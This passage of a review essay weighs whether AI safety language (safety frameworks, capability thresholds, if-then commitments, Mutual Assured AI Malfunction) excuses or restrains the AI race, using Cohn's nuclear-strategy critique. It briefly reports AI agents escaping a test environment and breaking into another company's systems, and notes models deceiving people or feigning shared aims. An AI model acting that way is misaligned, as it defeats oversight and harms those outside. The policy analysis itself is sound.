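Even a perfect experiment of this kind would test only a single reading, whereas Cohn's analysts used the vocabulary for years. Repetition might make the effect much larger, or the effect might wear off as "collateral damage" comes to mean dead civilians to everyone who says it. In *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, Logan (2025) argues that the public differs from national security elites partly because most people seldom think about nuclear weapons and know little about them. If so, it is risky to infer anything about professionals from how the public reacts to a phrase.

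The surveys also don't test Cohn's complaint, which was that she forgot about the civilians. Respondents are told how many civilians will die and asked for a decision. To detect the forgetting, a researcher has to leave the victims out of the question and see who mentions them.

A better study would teach people the language. Volunteers with no background in nuclear strategy would take a ten-week course covering the same facts and arguments. Half would learn them in the strategists' vocabulary and half in ordinary English. Within each half, some would study alone online, and others would study with working strategists, visit a submarine and have some prospect of a job.

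Everyone would write a short memo on whether to build a certain missile, once before the course, once at the end and once a year later. Readers who did not know which course the writer had taken would record whether each memo mentioned the people the missile might kill, or the option of not building it. If 60 per cent of the students taught in plain English mentioned the victims and 45 per cent of the others did, the study would need about 170 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

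If Cohn is right, the students who learned the jargon should mention the victims less often even if they studied alone. If Musgrave is right, the decline should appear mainly among students who joined the group, whichever vocabulary they learned. Afterwards, the researchers should also ask all the students about the same missile in plain English. Students who then mention the victims right away have picked up a habit of speech they can drop, which would be a much smaller change than the one Cohn feared.

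Ten weeks is still much shorter than a career. A longer study could interview people as they enter graduate programmes in security studies and again over the next several years, and do the same with similar applicants who went into other work. If Cohn's notes from her interviews with students survive, someone could start by comparing the answers.

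## The charge that AI safety language makes racing seem normal

AI companies and researchers have their own technical vocabulary for the catastrophes that AI might cause. Critics argue that this vocabulary makes racing rivals to build ever more powerful AI look responsible. The charge is close to Cohn's, although most of these critics came to it from other fields, such as safety engineering and the study of industrial accidents.

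### The vocabulary

A **frontier safety framework** is a company's published policy for handling dangerous abilities in its most capable models. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. "Scaling" means training larger models with more data and computing power. **Responsible scaling** means continuing to scale only with safeguards that keep up with what the models can do.

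The frameworks rely on **capability thresholds**, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger protection. A company might, for example, set a threshold at the ability to guide someone with no training in biology through making a dangerous virus. It tests each new model for this ability, and if a model has it, the company has to add safeguards before release, such as filters that block certain questions and better security against theft.

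A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. For a railway signal, it might list the ways the signal could fail, give evidence of how often each failure happens, and show that the combined failure rate stays below a set limit. AI companies now use the term for arguments that a model will not cause a disaster.

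### Old safety terms with new meanings

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism". By this they mean keeping the established terms of safety engineering while changing what those terms require.

Khlaaf and Myers West take their model of proper risk assessment from the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, was an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. In his approach, engineers estimate how likely a system is to hurt people, and society decides how much harm it will accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year for every million people, which he thought matched the risks people normally accept in daily life. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that in AI the same companies do both jobs.

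| Term | Established meaning | Meaning in AI, according to Khlaaf and Myers West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing a system from harming people, property or the environment in a given use | Making a model follow human intentions, or keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading |
| Safety case | Evidence that a system meets a risk limit that somebody has already set | A way of setting the target, or a safeguard in its own right |
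| Red-teaming | A staged attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond | Prompting a model to find harmful outputs |

Established standards also use numbers. A safety system at the third of four "integrity levels" may fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 of the times it is needed. An inspector can show that a faulty brake does not meet this standard, but nobody can show that a model falls short of a company's promise that it will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" if the company gives no probability and does not define a catastrophe.

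The same argument applies to military use, where standards require evidence about a specific job, such as identifying targets from intercepted phone calls in Arabic. Tests of general capability instead measure how well a model does on puzzles and other broad tasks. Khlaaf and Myers West compare the military standards to those in aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. An official who reads that a model has a safety case may assume that it meets the military standard and approve it for work nobody has tested it on. Khlaaf and Myers West cite the Defense Department's Task Force Lima, which chose capability evaluations over traditional safety methods and ended with the creation of a unit for rapid AI experiments.

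The complaint about missing numbers is convincing. The link to military use is weaker, because Khlaaf and Myers West do not name any official whom the borrowed terms misled. Their most disturbing examples are the Israeli army's targeting systems in Gaza, but they offer no evidence that the army adopted them because of how AI companies talk about safety. They also quote J. D. Vance, the American vice president, who said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". In their view, he could be so dismissive because the word "safety" had lost its connection with reliable machinery. That may be so, but Vance evidently felt no need to use the language of safety to make a race look respectable.

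They are also a little generous to the Cold War, because the limits they admire were for power stations. When Robert McNamara needed a number for how many Soviet citizens American missiles should be able to kill, his staff worked it out in secret memoranda.

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) make a related complaint about the word "alignment" in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. They say that to most people it suggests harmony between AI and human values, while in technical work it often means that a model does well on some narrow stand-in for those values, such as a score learned from people's preferences between pairs of answers. A company can therefore call a model aligned, benefit from the reassuring sense, and fall back on the technical one when somebody complains. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting", and add that speakers may do it without meaning to deceive. Their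 analysis is philosophical and doesn't measure how many people the word reassures. The experiments on euphemism suggest a real but modest effect, which is smaller for readers who know more.

### What OpenAI's framework permits

A policy can sound strict without restricting what anyone does. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri et al., 2025) examines each clause of the framework's April 2025 version to see whether it demands, requests, encourages or only allows an action.

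The framework is about "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. In their abstract, Coggins and colleagues shorten this to more than 1,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which is more exact than OpenAI's wording and omits the injuries. The framework prioritizes testing for three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can improve AI. A catalogue of AI risks kept at MIT has 24 categories, and Coggins and colleagues count 21 that OpenAI's priorities leave out.

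OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members and can reject its advice or decide without it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The group promises to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

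Two of the criticisms go too far. OpenAI removed the ratings "low" and "medium" from the framework because they had made no difference to what it did, so removing them changes very little. Coggins and colleagues overstate the effect when they say that the removal "encourages" the release of models with a medium capability for severe harm. They also stress that the framework is only a PDF file, but by that standard no written policy would require anything. Their finding about the chief executive is more serious, because a threshold is worth much less if one person may set aside its safeguards.

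The clause most relevant to racing allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another company releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more careful than the rival. These are real restrictions, and the clause mentions the danger of "a race to the bottom", but it still allows a rival's behaviour to affect what counts as safe enough.

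This could go wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one company's model creates a 1 per cent chance each year that someone uses it to kill thousands of people. A second company's model raises the total to only 1.2 per cent, since most attackers could have used the first model anyway. The second company might reasonably say that an extra 0.2 percentage points is not a meaningful increase. If five more companies do the same, the total reaches 2.2 per cent, more than double the original risk, though every company after the first can say it followed the rule.

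### Getting used to danger

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies may be drifting towards disaster as NASA did before it lost the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied that accident, coined the term **normalization of deviance** for what happens when people break a safety rule, see nothing bad happen, and come to treat breaking it as normal.

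Engineers had noticed on earlier flights that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Each time a shuttle came home safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers warned that cold weather might make the seals fail. By then they had to show that the launch was unsafe, when NASA should have had to show that it was safe. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off.

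Past success was much weaker evidence than it seemed. A rocket that fails once in every 50 launches still has about a two-thirds chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

Barkett and colleagues find four causes of such drift in earlier disasters and argue that all four are present in AI. Companies are under pressure to release products quickly. They treat each release that goes well as evidence that the next will too. Warnings from safety teams may not reach the people who decide. And companies write and enforce their own frameworks, much as Boeing employees did a large part of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, the airliner that crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. Even if no one is dishonest or careless, a company could complete every test in its framework and still become used to risks that would once have alarmed it.

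Language plays only a small part in this account. It is closer to Henry Nash's description of choosing bombing targets in an Air Force office, where mostly ambition and routine kept people doing the job. If this account is right, a company that wrote "thousands of dead people" instead of "severe harm" would probably still drift.

Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no proof, since the full evidence of drift usually comes out only after the accident. They also chose organisations that had failed and been thoroughly investigated, so their cases cannot show how often companies under the same pressures avoid disaster. They suggest telling drift from learning by looking at what prompts companies to change their frameworks. Changes that follow new safety findings are probably learning, while those that follow a rival's release are probably drift. This test can be tried on the companies'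 record of revisions.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into another company's live systems, according to an OpenAI report that Barkett and colleagues cite. They take the incident as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical. It also makes it harder to be reassured by a clean record, and it counts against Khlaaf and Myers West, who had dismissed worries about autonomous models' behavior as speculative.

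### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some writers on AI have borrowed directly from the nuclear strategists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that planning for superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, requires "thinking about the unthinkable", and credits Herman Kahn. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI company Scale.

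Their main idea is a form of deterrence. Suppose the United States starts a crash programme to build superintelligence before anyone else. China then faces two terrible possibilities. If the Americans lose control of the AI, it may kill everyone, including the Chinese. If they keep control, they may be able to dominate China permanently. China therefore has a strong reason to stop the programme before it succeeds, and several ways to do so. It could bribe an employee to tamper with the training data, hack the cooling system or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. The Americans can work this out in advance, so they do not try, and the same reasoning restrains China.

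Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the great powers' position. They want governments to make it more reliable by agreeing which kinds of sabotage are more serious than others, and by allowing inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots. They also propose an understanding that neither side will try to build data centres that cannot be attacked, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences.

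Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists the usual objections to the comparison: AI has thousands of peaceful uses, is hard to detect, comes mostly from private companies and is developing in ways that are hard to predict, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because the differences can be instructive. Khlaaf and Myers West are much more hostile to it, arguing that AI is not itself a weapon and that talk of a nuclear-style arms race serves to justify rushing it into military use. One of their examples is an article by Hendrycks and Schmidt.

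The charge is only partly fair. *Superintelligence Strategy* opposes an American Manhattan Project for AI and warns that a race for dominance "endangers all states". But it also says that adopting AI-enabled weapons is increasingly essential for military strength, so a reader could take it as support for at least part of the race.

The familiar name also makes the theory sound more secure than it is. The punishment for attacking under mutual assured destruction is the loss of your country, while under MAIM it is mainly the loss of your AI project. A leader might think that controlling superintelligence would be worth 100 times what the project costs. If he ignores the danger of losing control of it, the gamble is worth taking unless the chance of sabotage is above 99 per cent. His rivals could increase the penalty by threatening a wider war, but that would bring back the danger they were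 trying to avoid.

A country relying on MAIM also has to act before its rival finishes, based on whatever its spies can find out, whereas a country with missiles hidden on submarines can wait. By the nuclear strategists' own standard of stability, MAIM is more like keeping missiles in exposed silos. The inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would help, but only as long as both sides believed the results.

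### Races and enemies

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Khlaaf and Myers West cite, warned that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if no race is under way, because it may encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Such talk can also start a security dilemma, in which each government points to the other's progress to justify speeding up. The false "missile gap" had already shown that a country can race against an opponent that is behind it.

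Researchers use the phrase "arms race" more carefully than politicians do. According to Hatz, they tend to agree that it is the wrong term for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology, and many write of a "technology race" instead. Hatz also describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. Suppose a company would release an AI system when the risk of a serious accident had fallen to 4 per cent. A new safeguard halves the risk at every stage, so the company releases the system six months earlier, when the safeguard has cut the risk from 10 per cent to 5. The public then faces a 5 per cent risk instead of 4, even though the safeguard works. Safety measures could speed up a race in this way without changing how anybody thinks or talks.

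A more direct charge is that AI companies turn danger into a reason for speed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes company leaders who warn that powerful AI could be catastrophic, then say they must build it quickly before someone worse does. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner applied a version of this argument to countries in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He also argued that a lead of one or two years would give Americans a reasonable margin to make the technology safe, but a lead of a month or two might not.

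The argument could be correct if China would build superintelligence regardless of what the Americans did. But it can justify almost any speed, because a longer lead always leaves more time for safety. It also depends on a government being willing to slow down and use up its lead after years of telling its citizens they must win.

Scholars of securitization, the process of presenting something as a threat to survival, have a theory about why such arguments do harm. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why the great powers had so often failed to deal with earlier dangers to humanity. According to *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), he concluded that governments came to see these dangers as threats to the nation, and then competed for power when they needed to cooperate. The early history of the atomic bomb seems to fit this explanation.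 In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it thought the plan would preserve America's lead.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for both ways of describing the threat in 25 American texts about AI. Most of the scientific and technical texts presented AI as a danger to humanity. *Situational Awareness* was an exception, presenting China as the main threat and the United States and the "free world" as needing protection. Official texts varied too. A report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence referred to China 696 times, and about 11 per cent of its coded passages were about militarization and 3 per cent about regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, about 2 per cent were about militarization and 20 per cent about regulation.

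These counts partly reflect each body's purpose, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest. A national security commission would naturally write about adversaries. It is also hard to tell whether the national framing caused the failures that Sears studied. Governments that had already decided not to cooperate would have described the danger in national terms anyway. In that case, the language justified decisions made for other reasons, as Cohn suspected the strategists' reasoning did.

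A national framing does not always make things worse. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that wants to keep China from stealing its companies' models. If it forces those companies to improve their security, the models will also be harder for terrorists to steal. A government that requires safeguards against AI-designed viruses to protect its own citizens also protects everyone else's. So a speech about national security could lead either to faster development or to stricter rules, depending on whether the speaker thinks the main threat is the rival or the technology.

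### Looking for Cohn's evidence in AI

Cohn drew her conclusions from a year among the strategists, but nobody seems to have published a comparable study of a leading AI company. The nearest academic work is Ahmed and colleagues' 2024 ethnography of the AI safety community, which was based on the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found that close networks and shared jargon helped give the community influence, and they saw a risk that its members would all come to think alike.

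The writer Jasmine Sun has held long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at AI companies, which she calls "AI ethnographies". Qureshi, who interviewed her for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that these researchers acknowledge the risks and build AI anyway. Some are optimistic about what AI will do for humanity, some think it is coming whatever they do, and some fear ending up in a "permanent underclass". If these are their real motives, many of them could have joined the race without learning any special vocabulary.

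None of this work compares people before and after they learned the language of AI safety, so it cannot show whether the language changes them. Readers can still check AI texts for the features that Cohn noticed in nuclear ones. Khlaaf and Myers West, Coggins and colleagues, and Barkett and colleagues do not discuss Cohn, so most of the comparison has to be inferred.

#### Euphemism

Khlaaf and Myers West, like LaCroix and colleagues, object to words that promise too much, which is not quite the same as objecting to words that hide death. AI safety texts are often blunter about death than the nuclear strategists were. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "omnicide" and "global Russian roulette", and the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement refers to "the risk of extinction from AI".

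*Superintelligence Strategy* uses softer language when it turns from the disaster to what governments might do about it. Hendrycks and colleagues call missile strikes on data centres "kinetic attacks" and want to "limit collateral damage". Cohn's strategists spoke of one warhead "killing" another, and the victims of the paper's "maiming attacks" are similarly AI projects rather than people. Its chapter on deterrence recommends building data centres in remote places to keep cities out of the crossfire, but does not discuss the people who would be working in them during a strike. This comparison is an inference from the wording of a single document by three people, so it would be unfair to blame the whole field for such language.

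#### Pleasure and exclusion

There is very little evidence that insiders enjoy the vocabulary. MAIM is plainly a pun, and Hendrycks and colleagues nickname the policy of leaving AI companies alone the "YOLO" strategy, short for "you only live once". Cohn would probably have written both down. But she concluded that such jokes mattered because she noticed she was less frightened once she could make them, and a document can't show whether its writers had the same experience.

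There is better evidence that outsiders find the field hard to enter. The publication Transformer, whose main funder also pays for much AI safety research, describes a small community whose members often live together, date each other and read the same websites. Many of them publish on the AI Alignment Forum. To join it, a researcher must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. The AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual academic venues, and one reason they gave was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

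This resembles the closed circle that Cohn described, but friendships and funding seem to keep people out more than language does. The contempt is also mutual. Krueger has written that some established academics think the people on these forums are overconfident and know very little. Cohn had sensible questions brushed aside because she asked them in plain English, but nobody in Transformer's account reports that happening to them.

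People who work at AI companies or think tanks may know exactly what they would like to say but be discouraged from saying it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked research papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get approved. Several think tank analysts described similar self-censorship to Egeland and Pelopidas.

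#### The reference point

OpenAI defines severe harm in terms of people and money, at least on paper, whereas the strategists Cohn studied counted weapons. The clause about rivals is a partial exception because it makes a comparison with another company.

One way to find a theory's reference point is to change the number of deaths and see whether its answer changes. In MAIM, states have two reasons to sabotage a rival's AI project. The AI might kill everyone, or the rival might succeed and become too powerful. If someone proved that the AI would always obey its makers, the first reason would disappear, but MAIM would still predict sabotage because the second reason is sufficient. In this sense, its reference point is the power and survival of states.

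That fairly describes the prediction, but not what Hendrycks and colleagues care about. They recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. They want governments to keep the risk of losing control of AI near that level, and they fear that in a race some officials would accept a risk above 10 per cent. They are counting the people at risk, and Krauthammer's calculation about missiles included nothing comparable.

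#### Questions nobody asks

The nearest equivalent in AI to saying "peace" at Cohn's centre would be asking whether companies should build superintelligence at all. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers a moratorium but dismisses it in one paragraph as "more an aspiration than a viable plan". Its reasons are that armed forces want the abilities a moratorium would forbid and that there is no way to check compliance.

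A few pages later, Hendrycks and colleagues propose having AI systems inspect data centres and report whether they were producing dangerous models, without revealing other secrets. If such inspections could make MAIM more stable, they could presumably also help enforce a moratorium. Supporters of MAIM would probably reply that no country would agree to inspections without the threat of sabotage. That may be right, but it needs an argument, and a reader who has accepted deterrence as the framework may not notice that a moratorium is no longer being considered.

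Safety frameworks can also narrow a choice by leaving an option unlisted. In the part of OpenAI's framework that Coggins and colleagues quote, the Safety Advisory Group may, for example, decide that a model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, or decide that it has not and recommend no further action. Abandoning the model is not among the examples, though nothing in the passage forbids the group to recommend it. But in Sharon Weiner's experiment, more people declined to launch a nuclear strike when "don't launch" was on the list of options. A similar experiment could easily test whether people reviewing an imaginary AI model behave the same way.

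Other critics think AI safety language leaves out questions about war. Current Affairs' *“AI Ethics” Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use* complains that technology leaders warn of science-fiction disasters while armies are already using AI as a weapon. This complaint does not apply to Hendrycks and colleagues, who discuss military AI at length and recommend more of it. It fits OpenAI's framework better, which, according to Coggins and colleagues, calls for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but not of whether it could help develop lethal autonomous weapons.

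## The case that AI safety language restrains racing

Defenders of AI safety language think it does more to slow the race than to excuse it. They say it keeps attention on the worst outcome and gives governments something definite to regulate. Few of them have Cohn in mind, but their arguments are relevant to her charge.

### Talking openly about extinction

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those who signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in 2023. It says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as ...". Cohn reports nothing similar from her year among nuclear strategists, who considered people soft-headed for even using the word "peace".

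Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found similar language in three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The scientists warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and asked for international regulation. By Cohn's standard this is a large improvement on how nuclear strategists talked, because the scientists are talking about human losses.

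Politicians have picked up the warning. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, included it in a September 2023 speech, according to Bareis and Ackerl, who criticize the catastrophic view of AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU now supports a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

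But someone can speak plainly about mass death and still want the weapon. Herman Kahn wrote about a billion deaths without euphemism and favoured missile defence, and the company heads who signed the 2023 statement have kept building more powerful models.

Critics add that fear of a catastrophe can be a reason to build advanced AI first. *Against Aschenbrenner* applies Nathan Sears's theory to *Situational Awareness*, and argues that describing AI as a contest between nations makes that dangerous contest more likely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) says of lobbying that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they have "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Amazon, for example, told the US government in 2025 that policies promoting "technological dynamism and open markets" served national security best.

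But neither Amazon's argument nor President Trump's opposition to international rules depends on anyone fearing extinction. Uuk reports that Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". The critics' answer is a good fit for the company leaders who say they must build dangerous AI before someone worse does.

Whether a company has good reason to race depends less on how much it fears superintelligence than on what it expects its rivals to do. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if it builds superintelligence first, and a 20 per cent chance if a careless rival does. If the rival is certain to go ahead, the company should race. If there is only a 40 per cent chance that the rival would continue alone, the company should stop, because stopping lowers the risk to 8 per cent. Doubling both risks of catastrophe changes neither answer. People can learn from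 talk of extinction how much is at stake, but they also need a reason to think the rival might stop.

So this defence succeeds only if the warnings lead people who control the pace of development to question whether the race is inevitable, or to try to make it less inevitable. Company employees and executives called for a slowdown in 2026, which shows that people fluent in this language can at least ask for restraint.

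### If a model can do this, then

A stronger defence is that nobody can enforce a limit on something they cannot measure. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the first if-then policies in 2023, makes this case in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An **if-then commitment** is a promise that if a model reaches a capability threshold, its developer will delay releasing or even developing it until the required safeguards are in place.

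Karnofsky's main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. He considers a malicious person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model crosses what he calls a tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The company may then release the model only in a form that reliably keeps determined users from getting such advice. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A company that cannot do both should not even store the model.

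The ideal test would give novices the model and basic equipment, give a control group everything but the model, and count how many in each group succeeded. Nobody can run this test, because success would mean releasing a real weapon. Researchers can instead have people work with a harmless substitute, or ask the model questions about biology. Answering questions is much easier than guiding someone through the whole job, so a model that fails is probably far from the tripwire. A model that passes may be dangerous or may only be good at answering questions, so the company then needs to run the slower and more expensive tests.

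Karnofsky thinks people who disagree about AI can still agree on such a commitment. Those who expect dangerous models soon will expect it to lead to safeguards soon, and those who don't will expect it to require little beyond testing. He also hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to develop the safeguards they need before releasing their next model.

A published threshold also lets other people hold its author to it. Once Robert McNamara said how much destruction was enough, the budget director used the figure to argue for fewer missiles. But McNamara had probably chosen the figure to fit the missiles he wanted, and a company could choose its thresholds the same way.

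The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is meant to prevent this. A company that signs it must write a framework describing in advance the levels of risk it will accept and the safeguards each level requires. Before releasing a model, the company must identify and analyse the risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework and explain every later change. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies may choose how much risk they accept, but fixing the criteria beforehand keeps them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release.

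Signing the code is optional, but the AI Act behind it is law. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, explains that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and request corrections. The office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Martino Lena complains that companies still partly define what counts as safe and when they have tested enough, and do not have to disclose these as decisions.

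One clause of the code, which would have interested Cohn, requires each company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far. The estimate helps everyone prepare safeguards in time, but requiring it also treats the arrival of a more dangerous model as inevitable.

American states have moved more cautiously. California's law SB 53 requires the leading developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "critical first step" that should produce evidence for later policies. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that nothing yet sets a standard a model must meet before release. The day after Moses wrote this, the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading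 AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

Karnofsky concedes much to the critics. He says nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from "racing toward large commercial opportunities", and that governments will have to regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves. He also suggests that early commitments include an "escape clause" for when a rival without such commitments is close to building a more capable model. This is a sensible precaution for one company, but it releases the company from its commitments when the race is closest.

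Others doubt that anyone will stop at the tripwire. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that people writing such commitments in 2020 would have called for a pause if an AI deceived people or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done or nearly done such things, and development has continued. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would turn if-then commitments into an agreement between governments. One reader asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop when you get there".

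The main weakness of the argument that safety language restrains racing is that an if-then commitment lets a company go as fast as it likes until it reaches the threshold. The existence of these commitments therefore doesn't refute the charge that safety frameworks mainly make continued scaling look responsible. To refute it, companies would have to delay or abandon valuable models that crossed thresholds they had set before seeing the results, and outsiders would have to be able to check that they did. If companies usually revise the thresholds instead, the critics are right.

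### Experts who want to negotiate

Technical experts can also use a shared vocabulary to negotiate limits, as Emanuel Adler argued American arms controllers did before the ABM Treaty. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that AI researchers should do the same for military AI. Both work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory.

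Fujimoto and Benz base their case on verification. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Nobody can yet take a comparable measurement of an AI model to show a suspicious foreign government that the model will not escalate a crisis. Diplomats cannot invent such a test, so Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to work on it with arms control specialists. They suggest studying whether the computing power that goes into a military system predicts how dangerous it is, because inspectors might be able to monitor that.

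They acknowledge that the treaty banning biological weapons still has no formal verification system, partly because so many companies and laboratories use the same techniques for peaceful purposes, and that military AI will probably be harder to inspect. They also say that it may be too early for AI arms control, and that governments could start by telling one another more about their military AI.

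*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that even cooperation on safety could improve a rival's AI or reveal secrets about strategic technology. Hatz describes Ding's study of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that the more complex the technology, the more the two sides had to trust each other.

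One passage in Fujimoto and Benz supports the critics. Their "prominent example" of military AI arms control is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or deterrence by sabotage. Schelling would readily have called that arms control, but it contains no agreed limit on anyone's AI. Fujimoto and Benz also advise AI researchers to learn how arms controllers think about stability and deterrence. Cohn thought this kind of apprenticeship changed people, although Fujimoto and Benz expect some newcomers to question whether deterrence requires the ability to retaliate catastrophically.

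In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use strategists' tools to ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This reassurance would give those countries less reason to attack first. Their suggestions include public promises and instructions written into AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty.

Such measures might work without being fully convincing. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI could give one country overwhelming dominance, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would use that dominance to destroy their state. The combined risk is 12 per cent. If the leaders would go to war over any risk above 10 per cent, lowering the last estimate to 30 per cent would be enough, because the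 combined risk would fall to 9 per cent.

Patell and Guest explain why this is hard. A promise backed by reputation is believable only if the country would lose more than it gained by breaking it, and the gains from dominance could be enormous. The president who makes the promise may also be out of office when the AI arrives. A critic would add that this is restraint for a country that has already won the race. Patell and Guest's definition of restraint excludes the option of not building superintelligence, though they mention that option and do not claim that their strategy is the best.

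Papers like these show that the vocabulary lets people think about cooperation with an enemy. To answer the charge, the experts' ideas would also have to help limit some system that a government or company wanted to build. In June, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement. The ABM Treaty came eight years after Americans first made proposals to Soviet scientists, so it is too early to say that the experts have failed. But AI is developing much faster than missile defence did.

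### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Defenders can also reject the comparison with nuclear strategy. A nuclear warhead has one use, and only governments want it, whereas companies sell AI to people who need help with tax returns or computer code. The researchers who test AI for dangers do not choose cities to bomb. A company also doesn't need a theory of stability to explain why it wants a better model than its competitor's, because customers will pay for one.

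If profit is enough to drive the race, safety language may do little to justify it, which is a serious problem for the critics. But a company that sells to the public has its own reasons to sound responsible, and it employs many of the people who decide what "safe" means. People can also get used to danger without writing war plans. The physicists Hugh Gusterson studied at Livermore designed warheads and left the targeting to others, and they still learned to feel that the weapons were under control.

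Hatz's review of 43 studies shows that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where it fails. Many researchers have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Working out why such an agency might fail has directed attention to the advanced chips that AI needs. Inspectors could count chips more easily than they could monitor software, although chips, unlike uranium, do not emit radiation that inspectors could detect.

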